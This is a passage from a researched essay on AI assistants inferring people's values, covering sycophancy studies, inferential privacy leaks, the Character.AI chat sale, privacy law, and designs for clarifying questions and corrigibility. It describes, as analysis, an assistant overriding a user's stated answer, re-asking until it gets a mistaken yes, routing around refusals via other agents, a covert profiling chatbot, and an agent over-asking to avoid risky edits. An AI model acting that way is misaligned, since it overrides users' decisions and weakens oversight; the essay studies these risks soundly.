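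The researchers also tested whether information about a user makes a model more sycophantic. They gave 14 models messages designed to invite undue agreement, with or without a profile of the simulated user who sent them. Placing the profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation that revealed someone else's personality also raised it, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the information being about the user. OpenAI had also reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Information that helps an assistant learn what someone wants can therefore also make it less likely to tell her she is wrong.

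These studies measure what models say and what people reward, so they don't show that anyone's values have changed. The most direct evidence of an effect on people comes from earlier experiments that Yang and colleagues cite, in which talking to sycophantic models made people more extreme in their attitudes and more overconfident. A system that then learned from those people would learn partly from attitudes a chatbot had helped create.

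## Privacy and consent

The failures described so far start with a wrong reading or with a system that has changed the person it reads. Suppose instead that the traveller is pregnant and has told nobody, and the hotel assistant correctly works this out from her searches and a pharmacy receipt. It books her a quiet room near the lift, and she sleeps better than she would have otherwise. Many people would still object to what the assistant did, and could give at least four reasons.

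### What is wrong with an accurate reading

One reason is that she was entitled to decide whom to tell. In 1890 the American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described a right to decide how far one's thoughts and emotions reach other people, in a passage that Shmatikov quotes in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*. Some later philosophers define privacy as control over information about oneself, while others connect it to dignity or intimacy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If privacy is control, the assistant wrongs her even if it never uses what it has inferred. This view is harder to apply to a traveller who connected her email to the assistant herself, because she chose to share the emails but couldn't control an inference she didn't know they made possible.

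In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) sets out her theory of contextual integrity, which holds that every setting has norms about the flow of information. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal or expect to learn there. For example, patients tell doctors about their bodies but not their salaries, as Zimmer (2005) explains in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*. Norms of distribution determine who may pass the information on, and to whom. A flow that breaks either kind of norm violates privacy, even if the information was never secret.

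It is appropriate for the pharmacist who sold the traveller a pregnancy test to know about the purchase. If a travel assistant receives the same information, it has left the setting in which the traveller revealed it. The fact that she had already shared it with someone therefore doesn't justify the assistant having it.

The theory of contextual integrity is harder to apply where norms haven't settled, and few people have firm expectations yet about what an assistant may infer from a receipt. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes a further gap, which is that raw data such as GPS coordinates seem to have no meaning and so fall outside the norms entirely. Much of the data a system would use to learn a person's values is of this kind, including viewing times and deleted drafts. To protect that person, the norms would have to cover what the system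 infers as well as what it collects.

Another objection is that she should have authority over her own life. She may not want pregnancy to change how she travels, or may not have decided yet. An assistant that rearranges the trip makes that decision for her, even if it accurately predicts what she would choose. This objection applies more to the booking than to the reading, because it is about the assistant's failure to defer to her.

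Someone may later use an inference about a person's values against her. *Neuroimaging-based prediction of mental traits* (Eickhoff and Langner, 2019) describes a hypothetical insurer or hospital group that trains a model on its clients' data to predict illness. Hardly anyone would mind if it used the predictions to improve preventive care, but it could also use them to cancel people's insurance.

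These objections need different remedies. The assistant could remove most of the danger of misuse by deleting its conclusion after booking, and it could restore her authority by showing her the room and letting her decide. Neither step would give her back the choice of whether to disclose the pregnancy.

### The case for attentiveness

If a hotel receptionist sees a guest on crutches and offers a ground-floor room, most people would call it good service, even though the receptionist inferred something the guest didn't say. Friends and nurses make such inferences all day, and people would find them exhausting if they asked permission first. A question can also be more intrusive than an inference. For example, many travellers would rather be given a room near the lift than have an assistant ask whether they are pregnant.

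In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, the philosopher Jakob Mainz defends an "Inference Principle", which holds that someone who has obtained information legitimately can infer anything from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. One argument for the principle is that it would be strange to have a duty not to think about what one already knows.

The principle covers only the right to privacy, so an inference it permits could still wrong someone in another way, such as by taking a decision away from them. It also depends on what counts as obtaining information legitimately. If a chat log was legitimately obtained for answering a question but not for choosing advertisements, the principle permits much less than it seems to.

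Unlike with an AI assistant, a guest on crutches can see the receptionist looking, and the receptionist will probably forget the crutches within a week and keeps no record that anyone could buy. The argument from attentiveness is therefore strongest when a system uses an inference immediately, for the person it concerns, and then discards it.

Even then, a helpful assistant can reveal what it has noticed. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *InferPriv*. They gave five models stored memories about invented users, including records that pointed to a health condition, a religion or money trouble. The models then answered routine messages about hotels, meals and transport. In one example, an assistant booking for a user with diabetes asks the travel coordinator for a low-sugar breakfast and a refrigerator for medical supplies. The coordinator can guess the condition from these requests,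 even though the assistant never mentions it.

To measure this, another model read only the reply and made three guesses about the sender. The researchers counted a leak if any of five sampled replies revealed the attribute. They subtracted the rate for users without the sensitive records and considered only tasks that could be done without using those records. When told not to overshare, three of the models named the attribute in under 1% of cases, but the guesser still identified it in 16% to 25%. For the one model tested this way, neither more reasoning nor removing the name of the condition from its memory helped. The users were synthetic, and an ordinary hotel clerk may not try to guess anything. But the leaks came from accommodations nobody had asked for, which is the kind of help the argument from attentiveness supports.

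### What ordinary text reveals

In 2023 Staab, Vero and colleagues showed in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could profile people from casual writing. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit users and labelled eight attributes by hand, including age, income and place of birth. The best of nine models matched the label with its first guess about 85% of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human labelling. In one example, a user complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work, and GPT-4 recognised this as a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne. Standard tools for removing personal details left enough clues for many such inferences.

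The researchers chose the labels by reading the comments, so the 85% measures agreement with careful human guesses. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026), a later study, had people's own answers to check against. It analysed the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users described their own age, gender, religion or similar traits, then used an open model to infer three attributes from the rest.

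| Attribute | Score when always guessing the commonest answer | Model's score | Where the model failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.86 | It recognised only 53% of Pakistani users |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.76 | It took 165 of 360 women for men |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.51 | It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over |

The scores are F1 scores, where 1 is perfect. When the model correctly inferred a user's country or gender, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages. Its errors followed stereotypes. It treated technical questions as a sign that the user was a man, and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. Inference therefore exposes some people and misidentifies others. For example, an assistant that treated a female Nigerian engineer as an American man would have inferred her country and gender without her permission, and incorrectly.

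The model dates from 2024, and newer ones may infer more. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) describes a system that goes beyond inferring traits to identifying people, by matching pseudonymous profiles to the same person's writing elsewhere. It found up to 68% of the true matches, with 90% of its proposed matches correct, while the best method without a language model found almost none.

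People also volunteer a lot of personal information. It appeared in about 34.5% of the 1.24 million messages in Zaman and Garimella's full collection. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports health disclosures in about a fifth of 179,057 ChatGPT conversations.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot with a hidden task. It might appear to be a travel assistant while steering the conversation towards questions whose answers revealed where the user lived or their age. Although such a chatbot asks questions, it is reading these details rather than asking for them, because the user answers only to plan a trip.

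### Why agreement is hard to give

Nissenbaum (2011) argues in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* that clearer privacy policies won't fix the model of notice and consent, because it assumes that people can understand all the relevant facts when they agree. When a system infers people's values from their data, some of those facts don't exist yet. Eickhoff and Langner point out that questionnaire answers mostly serve the purpose they were collected for, while researchers can later run a brain scan through predictive models that nobody had thought of when it was taken. Their example, which they call fictional, is a medical scan reused to look for tendencies towards violence or political extremism.

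A system could ask for consent to each inference separately, but the question may disclose the inference. Asking "May I work out whether you are pregnant?" reveals the assistant's suspicion to the traveller and to anyone who can see her screen.

Data about one person also reveal information about others. Gumbo, the assistant that planned a participant's cross-country move, used messages from a roommate who had not consented. Models that predict traits from brain scans learn from several hundred volunteers who consent to the use of their own scans, but the models also work on people who never took part.

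Refusing to be read can itself reveal information. Suppose 30% of people have a condition that an assistant could detect, and that 20% of them refuse to be read, compared with 5% of everyone else. People who have the condition and refuse are then 6% of the population (0.3 × 0.2), and people who don't have it and refuse are 3.5% (0.7 × 0.05), so someone who refuses has a 63% chance of having the condition. The same problem arises whenever people with more to hide are more likely to refuse. To respect a refusal, a system would have to avoid inferring anything from it.

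### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Permission also depends on who holds the data. Character.AI let people talk for weeks or months with invented characters, some of them presented as therapists or physicians, and stored every exchange. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). It had told users in its privacy policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

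In November, Character.ai signed an opening deal to sell its platform for $10 million to Smirks and Pangs, a company formed in Delaware days earlier. Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal needed a court order to transfer the chats without asking users again, and that the promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed. Rijo also reports, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (2026), that an earlier draft contract for bidders left out all nine conditions that a group of states had set on user data.

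Forty-two state attorneys general objected to Character.AI's sale of user chats, which covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026) describes three complaints about the terms: the buyer didn't have to follow the existing privacy policy, users couldn't delete their data before the transfer, and nothing limited what the buyer could do with the data, including reselling it. The sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged, who had neither written the scores nor agreed to them.

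The auction raised the price to over $32 million and changed some terms. On 2 December the company announced that Smirks and Pangs had won. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), user information moves with the platform so that people can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. The sale excludes the accounts and associated data of users under 18. The company denies that this is a sale to a data buyer. The court was due to consider the deal on 7 and 8 December.

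Excluding minors' accounts meets one of the states' main concerns, although it may not protect someone who wrote to a "therapist" at 16 and has since turned 18. On the other complaints, the announcement says only that the buyer is committed to maintaining the company's privacy standards. It doesn't mention a right to delete data before the transfer or a limit on resale. The court could still add such conditions. When the genetic testing company 23andMe sold its customers' DNA data in bankruptcy for $305 million, the buyers agreed to new limits on its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

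Keeping the service running benefits users who want their old conversations, but they shared those conversations with one company under one set of promises. By Nissenbaum's account, transferring them on different terms breaks the norms of distribution even if the new owner never reads them. The case also makes the danger of later misuse less speculative, because the original company could have had good intentions and still transferred the conversations when it ran out of money.

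### What the law covers

Laws that might protect people from being read differ on whether they cover the raw signal, what someone infers from it, or both.

| Law or text | Raw signals | Inferences |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection regulation (GDPR) | Yes, if they relate to an identifiable person | Yes, on the same condition |
| EU AI Act, rules on emotion recognition | The rules apply to the system, not the recording | Yes, for emotions and intentions inferred from biometric data |
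| Chile's constitution and Emotiv ruling | Yes | The constitution covers them; the ruling concerned recordings |
| Colorado, 2024 | Yes, if meant for identifying someone | Yes, for listed subjects such as health and religion |
| California, in force 2025 | Yes | Partly, as ordinary personal information |
| Montana, in force 2025 | Yes, but not physical effects such as pupil dilation | Unclear |
| Connecticut, in force 2026 | Yes, from the central nervous system only | Partly, through a right to see them |
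| MIND Act, a US Senate bill of 2025 | Would order a study | Would order a study |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2025 | Yes, but not binding | Yes, but not binding |

The GDPR seems to protect inferred data more than Zaman and Garimella claim. They follow the legal scholars Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt in arguing that the regulation offers such data virtually no protection. But it defines personal data as any information relating to an identifiable person, and its definition of profiling includes predicting someone's preferences. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. In 2022 it held that data that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, such as a partner's name, gets the stricter protection given to sensitive data.

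Rights over inferences are weaker, though. People can take the data they provided to another service, but not what a company has concluded from them. Companies also don't always need consent. They can use ordinary data if they have a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own interests, while sensitive data require explicit consent or another listed ground. Truly anonymous data fall outside the regulation, but redacted chats may not qualify because they can still identify people.

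The AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools since February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. An employee's consent doesn't lift the ban. The Act's examples of emotions include satisfaction, so an office version of the EEG decoder that detected satisfaction with images would probably be illegal. But the ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, so it wouldn't cover an employer who inferred dissatisfaction from the wording of someone's messages. Outside work and school, the Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires those who use it to inform the people exposed to it.

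Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require legal protection for brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator, then bought a headset from the US company Emotiv, and the company stored recordings of his brain activity. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete them. Emotiv argued that it used anonymised data for research, but the court held that research needed its own specific consent.

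In the United States, Colorado and Connecticut require consent before a company processes neural data that their laws cover, and Montana requires express consent. California instead lets people limit some uses, and its definition of neural data excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information. The MIND Act, as introduced, would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study neural data and related signals such as eye movements, but wouldn't regulate them itself. UNESCO's recommendation on neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, covers neural data and other data that reveal mental states.

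Most neural data laws protect information based on its source. Several of them apply if a headset detects that a traveller dislikes a hotel, but they mostly don't apply if an assistant infers the same thing from how quickly she scrolls past it. Yet current systems learn far more from scrolling and chats than from brain data.

### Whether a privacy cost can replace consent

Some legal rules require weighing privacy against other interests, while others forbid a practice except in listed situations. Designers can similarly add a penalty to the system's objective for reading someone's values directly, or forbid the system from doing so without permission.

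The hotel example can test the first option. Let V be what the right hotel is worth to the traveller, with the wrong one worth −V. Reading is again 97% accurate at a cost of 0.2, and asking 90% accurate at a cost of 1. Before counting any harm, the gain from reading instead of asking is:

(0.94V − 0.2) − (0.8V − 1) = 0.14V + 0.8

A harm of 25 outweighs this gain when V is 100 but not when V is 200. For any finite harm, the gain outweighs the harm if V is large enough.

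Suppose again that only one traveller in ten would suffer that harm, and the assistant can't tell which. It could also ask for permission first, which takes another 1. Suppose the travellers who would suffer the harm always refuse, and the assistant then asks them which hotel they want.

| V | Read everyone | Ask everyone which hotel | Ask permission to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
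| 100 | 91.3 | 79.0 | 91.3 |
| 1,000 | 937.3 | 799.0 | 924.7 |

When the stakes are low, the penalty for harm protects people surprisingly well, even without a rule about consent. The assistant asks permission because it learns from the answer who would be harmed. Once the stakes (V) pass about 101, it reads everyone without asking, so people lose this protection when the decision matters most.

Someone who sees the loss of privacy purely as a harm might accept this. With V at 1,000, a traveller who would suffer the 25 still does better by being read, so by her own accounting she should agree. The result is objectionable only if her refusal counts for something beyond the harm it prevents, which is the premise of the objections about control and authority. If those objections are right, no finite number in the objective can represent consent, because the system would be substituting its own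 estimate for a decision that belongs to her.

The estimate may also be too low, especially if it comes from a digital twin, because twins rated online targeting as less intrusive than people did. It could leave out the roommate whose messages the system reads in the process.

A large enough penalty for reading people without permission can work in a narrow product. If the penalty were 1,000, the hotel would have to be worth more than about 7,100 before the assistant read anyone without permission, and no hotel on this scale is worth that much. The approach fails when the stakes have no obvious ceiling. The AI in Yudkowsky's shutdown example is choosing what happens to the whole future, so it could justify almost any reading despite the penalty.

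Designers could instead apply the penalty only when the system lacks permission. The penalty would then track consent more closely. But the system would also gain from getting a "yes" by asking leading questions or asking when people are tired, and agreement obtained in those ways has little moral weight.

An absolute rule that forbade any chance of reading someone without permission would stop the assistant from opening an inbox, because other people wrote most of the messages in it. A workable rule has to cover particular actions, such as opening an account that the user hasn't connected. Engineers can then enforce it with access controls, so that the system can't override it for a large enough benefit. Most people would also want exceptions. If the traveller collapses in her hotel, she would probably want the assistant to search her records for allergies and tell the paramedics.

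The GDPR allows the use of sensitive data to protect someone's life when she is unable to consent. This exception is much narrower than a rule that lets a system read her values whenever the benefit is large enough, because it doesn't apply if she can be asked. But a system that decides for itself whether she can answer could still apply the exception too broadly.

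## Getting systems to ask and to heed the answer

An assistant can ask the traveller which hotel she wants and then book the other one, because it gives more weight to her email than to her answer. Another assistant might obey every answer she gives but hardly ever ask. Designers who want people's answers to settle what they want therefore have to get a system to ask when it should and stop it from treating the answer as just more evidence.

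### Simulating the answer first

Language models often guess what an ambiguous request means when they could ask. One common remedy is to make the model ask questions until its uncertainty falls below a threshold, but this ignores whether the answers would change what it does. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, describe a method called REVOIR that estimates the value of information of each question instead. It uses an ordinary language model with no extra training:

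1. The model lists several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation so far.
2. It drafts several questions. For each one, it picks a possible meaning, writes the answer that a user who meant this would give, and updates its scores.
3. It estimates how good its best action would be after each simulated answer. It averages these estimates and subtracts the user's effort in reading the question and answering it.
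4. It estimates the value of acting at once. If the user can correct it afterwards, it simulates the correction too, and counts both the value of a second attempt and the effort of correcting.
5. It asks only if asking has the higher estimate.

The fourth step can reverse the decision. Suppose the Lisbon assistant is 60% sure that the traveller wants hotel A, she notices and corrects any wrong booking, and each question or correction lowers her payoff by 1. Booking A at once is then worth 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 9.6 on average. If her answers are right 90% of the time, asking first is worth 10 − 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9, so the assistant should book A and let her correct the booking if it is wrong. If each cancellation also lowers her payoff by 3, booking at once is worth 8.4 and asking first is worth 8.6, so the assistant should ask. This calculation applies only to mistakes she notices in time to correct.

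Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on a simulated household robot that cooks for users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. Given examples of users to learn from, it satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR. REVOIR also did about 6 percentage points better than a robot that always asked. That suggests its advantage came partly from how it used the answers, and keeping a separate running estimate for each preference did help substantially.

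In a second test, on ambiguous factual questions, the researchers compared a setting where the first answer was final with one where the user could correct it. With a small model, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and its total number of questions and corrections fell, while the total for every other method rose. Ordinary reasoning models asked very few questions when their reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think these models use the extra reasoning to write a better answer and don't consider whether they need more information. If so, better reasoning alone won't make a model ask questions.

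Language models played the users in both tests. People who checked the simulated user's decisions to accept or reject an answer agreed with 72 of 89. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead, so it would miss cases like the earlier one, where a single answer couldn't change the booking but two could.

### Combining past choices with questions

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a similar calculation but also let the model read a user's values from past choices. In one task, it sees which flights a user chose in five earlier rounds and has to predict which of three new ones she would pick. Each flight has eight features, including price, airline and number of stops. The model first estimates what she cares about from her choices, then asks the question whose expected gain most exceeds the burden of asking it. It stops when no question is worth asking. Bıyık and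 colleagues also recommended that robots read first and then ask.

Across all the tasks, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It also responded to the stakes. When a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as a correct guess in an animal game, it kept asking for several rounds after a confidence-based method had stopped. But in a test that combined these two games, it did worse than the best alternative at the two highest penalties per question. At the highest penalty, it scored −0.96, while a model that asked nothing scored 0, so it was asking questions whose benefit was smaller than the penalty.

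These methods depend on a language model's judgement of what is worth knowing, which varies between models. De Lima and Yang (2026), in *On Open-Ended Information Seeking for Information Elicitation Agents*, had 11 models judge whether various arguments were worth pursuing for a given purpose. Most correlations between pairs of models were between 0.2 and 0.6. In that study, no decision depended on the information, so it doesn't directly test the estimates in REVOIR or the flight task. But it suggests that how often an assistant asks could depend heavily on which model it uses.

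In the flight task, the user's history is part of the model's input, so the model doesn't decide whether to read it. The method counts the user's time and effort in answering against asking, but it doesn't count the harm of being read. It can therefore reduce the number of questions without giving an assistant any reason to read less.

### Training a model to ask

A model can also learn to ask through training. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, give the example of someone who asks for an amount from a financial table that lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. Their method, CIGAsk, adds two rewards to the usual one for a correct final answer. One scores each clarifying question by how much the user's reply helps:

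reward for a question ∝ log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model calculates these probabilities, so the reward doesn't drift as training changes the model. The other reward depends on when the model asks: it gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. It gets no bonus for not asking about a clear request, since otherwise it could collect easy rewards by staying silent.

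On questions about financial tables, the larger of two trained models asked for clarification on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Without this training, the same model was told it could either ask or answer, and it asked on about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. Permission alone did not lead it to ask at the right times. Even the trained model often asked unnecessarily, because only about 16% of requests in the dataset were ambiguous, so about 61% of the requests it asked about would have been clear.

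The training needs a known correct answer for every request and a label showing whether the request is ambiguous. Both exist for financial tables. For someone's values, a designer would have to get the answers and labels from the person or from an earlier reading of her, and either source could be wrong.

Companies have published little about how often deployed agents ask. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it. This doesn't show whether it asked at the right moments. For example, Cursor's coding agent at one point asked too often because asking let it avoid risky edits. Anthropic also found that new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users may have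 tired of approving each step, or they may have learned when the agent is reliable.

### Making the answer binding

In REVOIR and the flight task, an answer changes the model's estimate of what the user wants, and the model then acts on that estimate. If the other evidence is strong enough, the model can act against the answer. The table compares four designs that limit such overrides or the behaviour that leads to them.

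| Design | What it guarantees | What it assumes | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her "no" rules out an action | The assistant won't take that action | It asks her, and recognises the same action in another form | Good actions that she refuses by mistake |
| No access to some data | It can't read those data | Other data don't reveal the same thing | Poorer guesses and more questions |
| No credit for influencing her | It gains nothing by changing her | Designers can specify what counts as influence | Help that works by changing people |
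| Deference ranked above the task | It waits for approval, however sure it is | The system really has this ranking | A delay before each action |

A binding answer restricts the assistant to the actions she hasn't ruled out, and it chooses the one with the highest expected payoff among them. In the hotel example, suppose her email points to B and she says A. The assistant thinks B is about 70% likely to be right, so by its estimate, obeying her lowers the expected payoff by about 8. The loss averages 1.4 over all bookings, including the many where the email and her answer agree.

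A binding answer also removes the assistant's reason to read her email first. If the assistant must book whatever she names, nothing in her email can change the booking, so reading it only wastes 0.2. This reverses the earlier result, in which her answer was worthless once the assistant had read her email.

However, this holds only if the assistant has to ask. If it can choose, it will read her email and book without asking, because that yields 9.2 instead of 7. Making answers binding gives it another reason not to ask, since an answer might force it to book what it believes is the wrong hotel. So designers also need a rule about which decisions require an answer, such as any booking she can't cancel, and the assistant must not be able to waive that rule whenever its own calculation favours acting.

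The assistant could also get around a refusal by asking again. If she approves something by mistake 10% of the time, and her mistakes are independent, asking three times gives a 27% chance of at least one mistaken "yes". A refusal therefore has to stand until she raises the matter again herself. It also has to rule out indirect routes, such as getting another agent to make the booking.

### Withholding data

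Designers can instead use access controls to keep the assistant out of her email. It then has only its original 60% estimate, and asking is worth 7 compared with 2 for booking at once, so it asks without any special rule.

The loss is 2.2 per booking, the difference between 9.2 and 7. It rises with the stakes, to about 141 when the right hotel is worth 1,000. The protection also fails if the assistant infers the same information from her casual messages or persuades her to connect the account.

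Withholding data from the assistant makes her answer more useful to it, but doesn't oblige it to follow that answer. The assistant might not even defer more, since in some of Garber and colleagues' games an AI with less information waited for approval less often.

### Removing the gain from influence

An assistant that has to follow her answer may still try to change it. In 2022 Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed objectives that give a system no credit for doing so. The designers first mark some part of the world as "delicate", such as a person's opinions or preferences. The system then scores each action by the effects that reach its reward without passing through that part. In a causal influence diagram, this removes the paths from the decision to the reward that run through the person's preferences:

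score of an action = expected reward if the action is taken but her preferences stay as they would have been under a default action

Armstrong and colleagues' remedy for leading questions follows the same pattern. The default is a neutral question, and the assistant pursues the answer the traveller would have given to it.

This guarantee removes only the system's incentive to change her preferences. The system may still change them by accident, so the method suits preferences that stay fairly stable when nobody is trying to change them. Designers also have to choose the default and, as with Armstrong's remedy, may have to let the system read her more to estimate what would have happened under that default. The method also makes the system less useful, because it gets no credit for good influence. An AI piano teacher built this way would have no incentive to help a reluctant pupil come to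 love playing.

### Putting deference first

Uncertainty about the goal gives a robot in the off-switch game a reason to wait, and reading takes that reason away. Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes waiting an objective in its own right. The agent has five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for a person's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Make only true statements.
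4. Avoid side effects, especially those that are hard to reverse.
5. Do the task well.

The agent adds up its scores on all five objectives, weighted so that the lower ones can't outweigh the higher ones. Suppose deference has a weight of 100 and the task a weight of 1. Waiting scores +1 on deference and acting without approval scores −1, so acting puts the agent 200 points behind waiting. If the task score ranges from −10 to 10, acting can gain back at most 20 of those points. Further conditions on the weights ensure that gains on truthfulness and side effects can't make up the rest.

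The agent's confidence doesn't affect this comparison, so it waits whether it is 60% sure or certain. The problem of fully updated deference therefore doesn't arise within the model. Nayebi proves that every optimal policy in a one-round game waits for approval, whatever each side knows and even if the person makes mistakes.

Waiting for approval doesn't guarantee a good result, because people can approve harmful actions. To show that the person benefits on average, Nayebi adds two conditions from earlier work by Carey and Everitt. The person must refuse whenever their information suggests that the action would be worse than shutting down, and shutting down at the start must not be harmful on average. Someone who approves fifty actions a day without reading them would find the first condition hard to meet.

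An AI that defers to its user may give up less than it first appears if it can explain itself. In Garber and colleagues' file-deletion game, an AI that always deferred to the user earned an average of 1, and one that sometimes bypassed the user earned 1.75. Nayebi's agent can also send messages. If it tells the user which kind of code it has, the user can approve in exactly the two cases where running the code helps, and the average rises to 2. This assumes that messages take no effort and that the user understands them.

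The proof for longer interactions is much less reassuring. It uses a discount factor γ, which is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The proof requires the safety margins to exceed anything the agent could gain later by misbehaving now. But the margin for the fourth objective is smaller than that objective's weight, while the bound on later gains is more than 8 × γ/(1 − γ) times that weight. The margin can therefore exceed the bound only if γ is below 1/9, and an agent that discounts the future that steeply could hardly plan ahead.

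Nayebi acknowledges that the framework is not a ready-made solution for today's language models. Designers would have to train a system to have these five objectives, and the chance of failure grows with the errors in what it learns. The objectives also don't forbid reading people's values directly. Unless the designers count a loss of privacy as a side effect, the agent could go through the traveller's email, describe the hotel it prefers using the true statements most likely to persuade her, and then wait for her approval.

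### What developers tell their models

Developers of commercial models write down how they want a model to treat people's wishes and train it to follow the document. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. It says that models should serve what people value and that an instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of that, which leaves room for other evidence. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of people's intentions and preferences.

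The Spec also limits what a model may do with that understanding. It says a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and may raise this with her. For example, it can point out that she might regret sending an angry email. But it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual choice as "a decision the user has already made".

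That rule would stop a model from using a digital twin's answer in place of the person's. If the traveller says "book the cheap one" and the assistant expects her to regret it, the assistant should tell her why and book it if she insists. Her answer is binding even though the assistant's prediction may be better.

The Spec is more permissive about reading. Mowshowitz reports that under the Spec, a model should use what it knows about a user without overriding the details of her request or revealing private information, and should work this knowledge in silently or naturally where possible. Using the knowledge silently avoids awkward remarks, but the user can't correct an inference she doesn't know the model has made. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

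Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, takes a similar position on intent. Under it, Claude should look beyond the literal request to the person's deeper goals and unstated standards, without assuming too much about what she really wants, and should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. Claude should also care about people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. Mowshowitz thinks the main difference is that OpenAI relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character and virtue. Anthropic's approach depends more on Claude's judgement about when an inference has gone too far.

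The constitution relies less on that judgement for matters of human oversight, however. Anthropic asks Claude to generally prioritize not undermining legitimate oversight over its broader ethical views, though Claude may object and may refuse to take part in something it finds wrong. Anthropic does this because training is imperfect, so a model could have mistaken values without knowing it. Such a model might be confident that it had read people correctly, but that confidence would not justify letting it overrule them.
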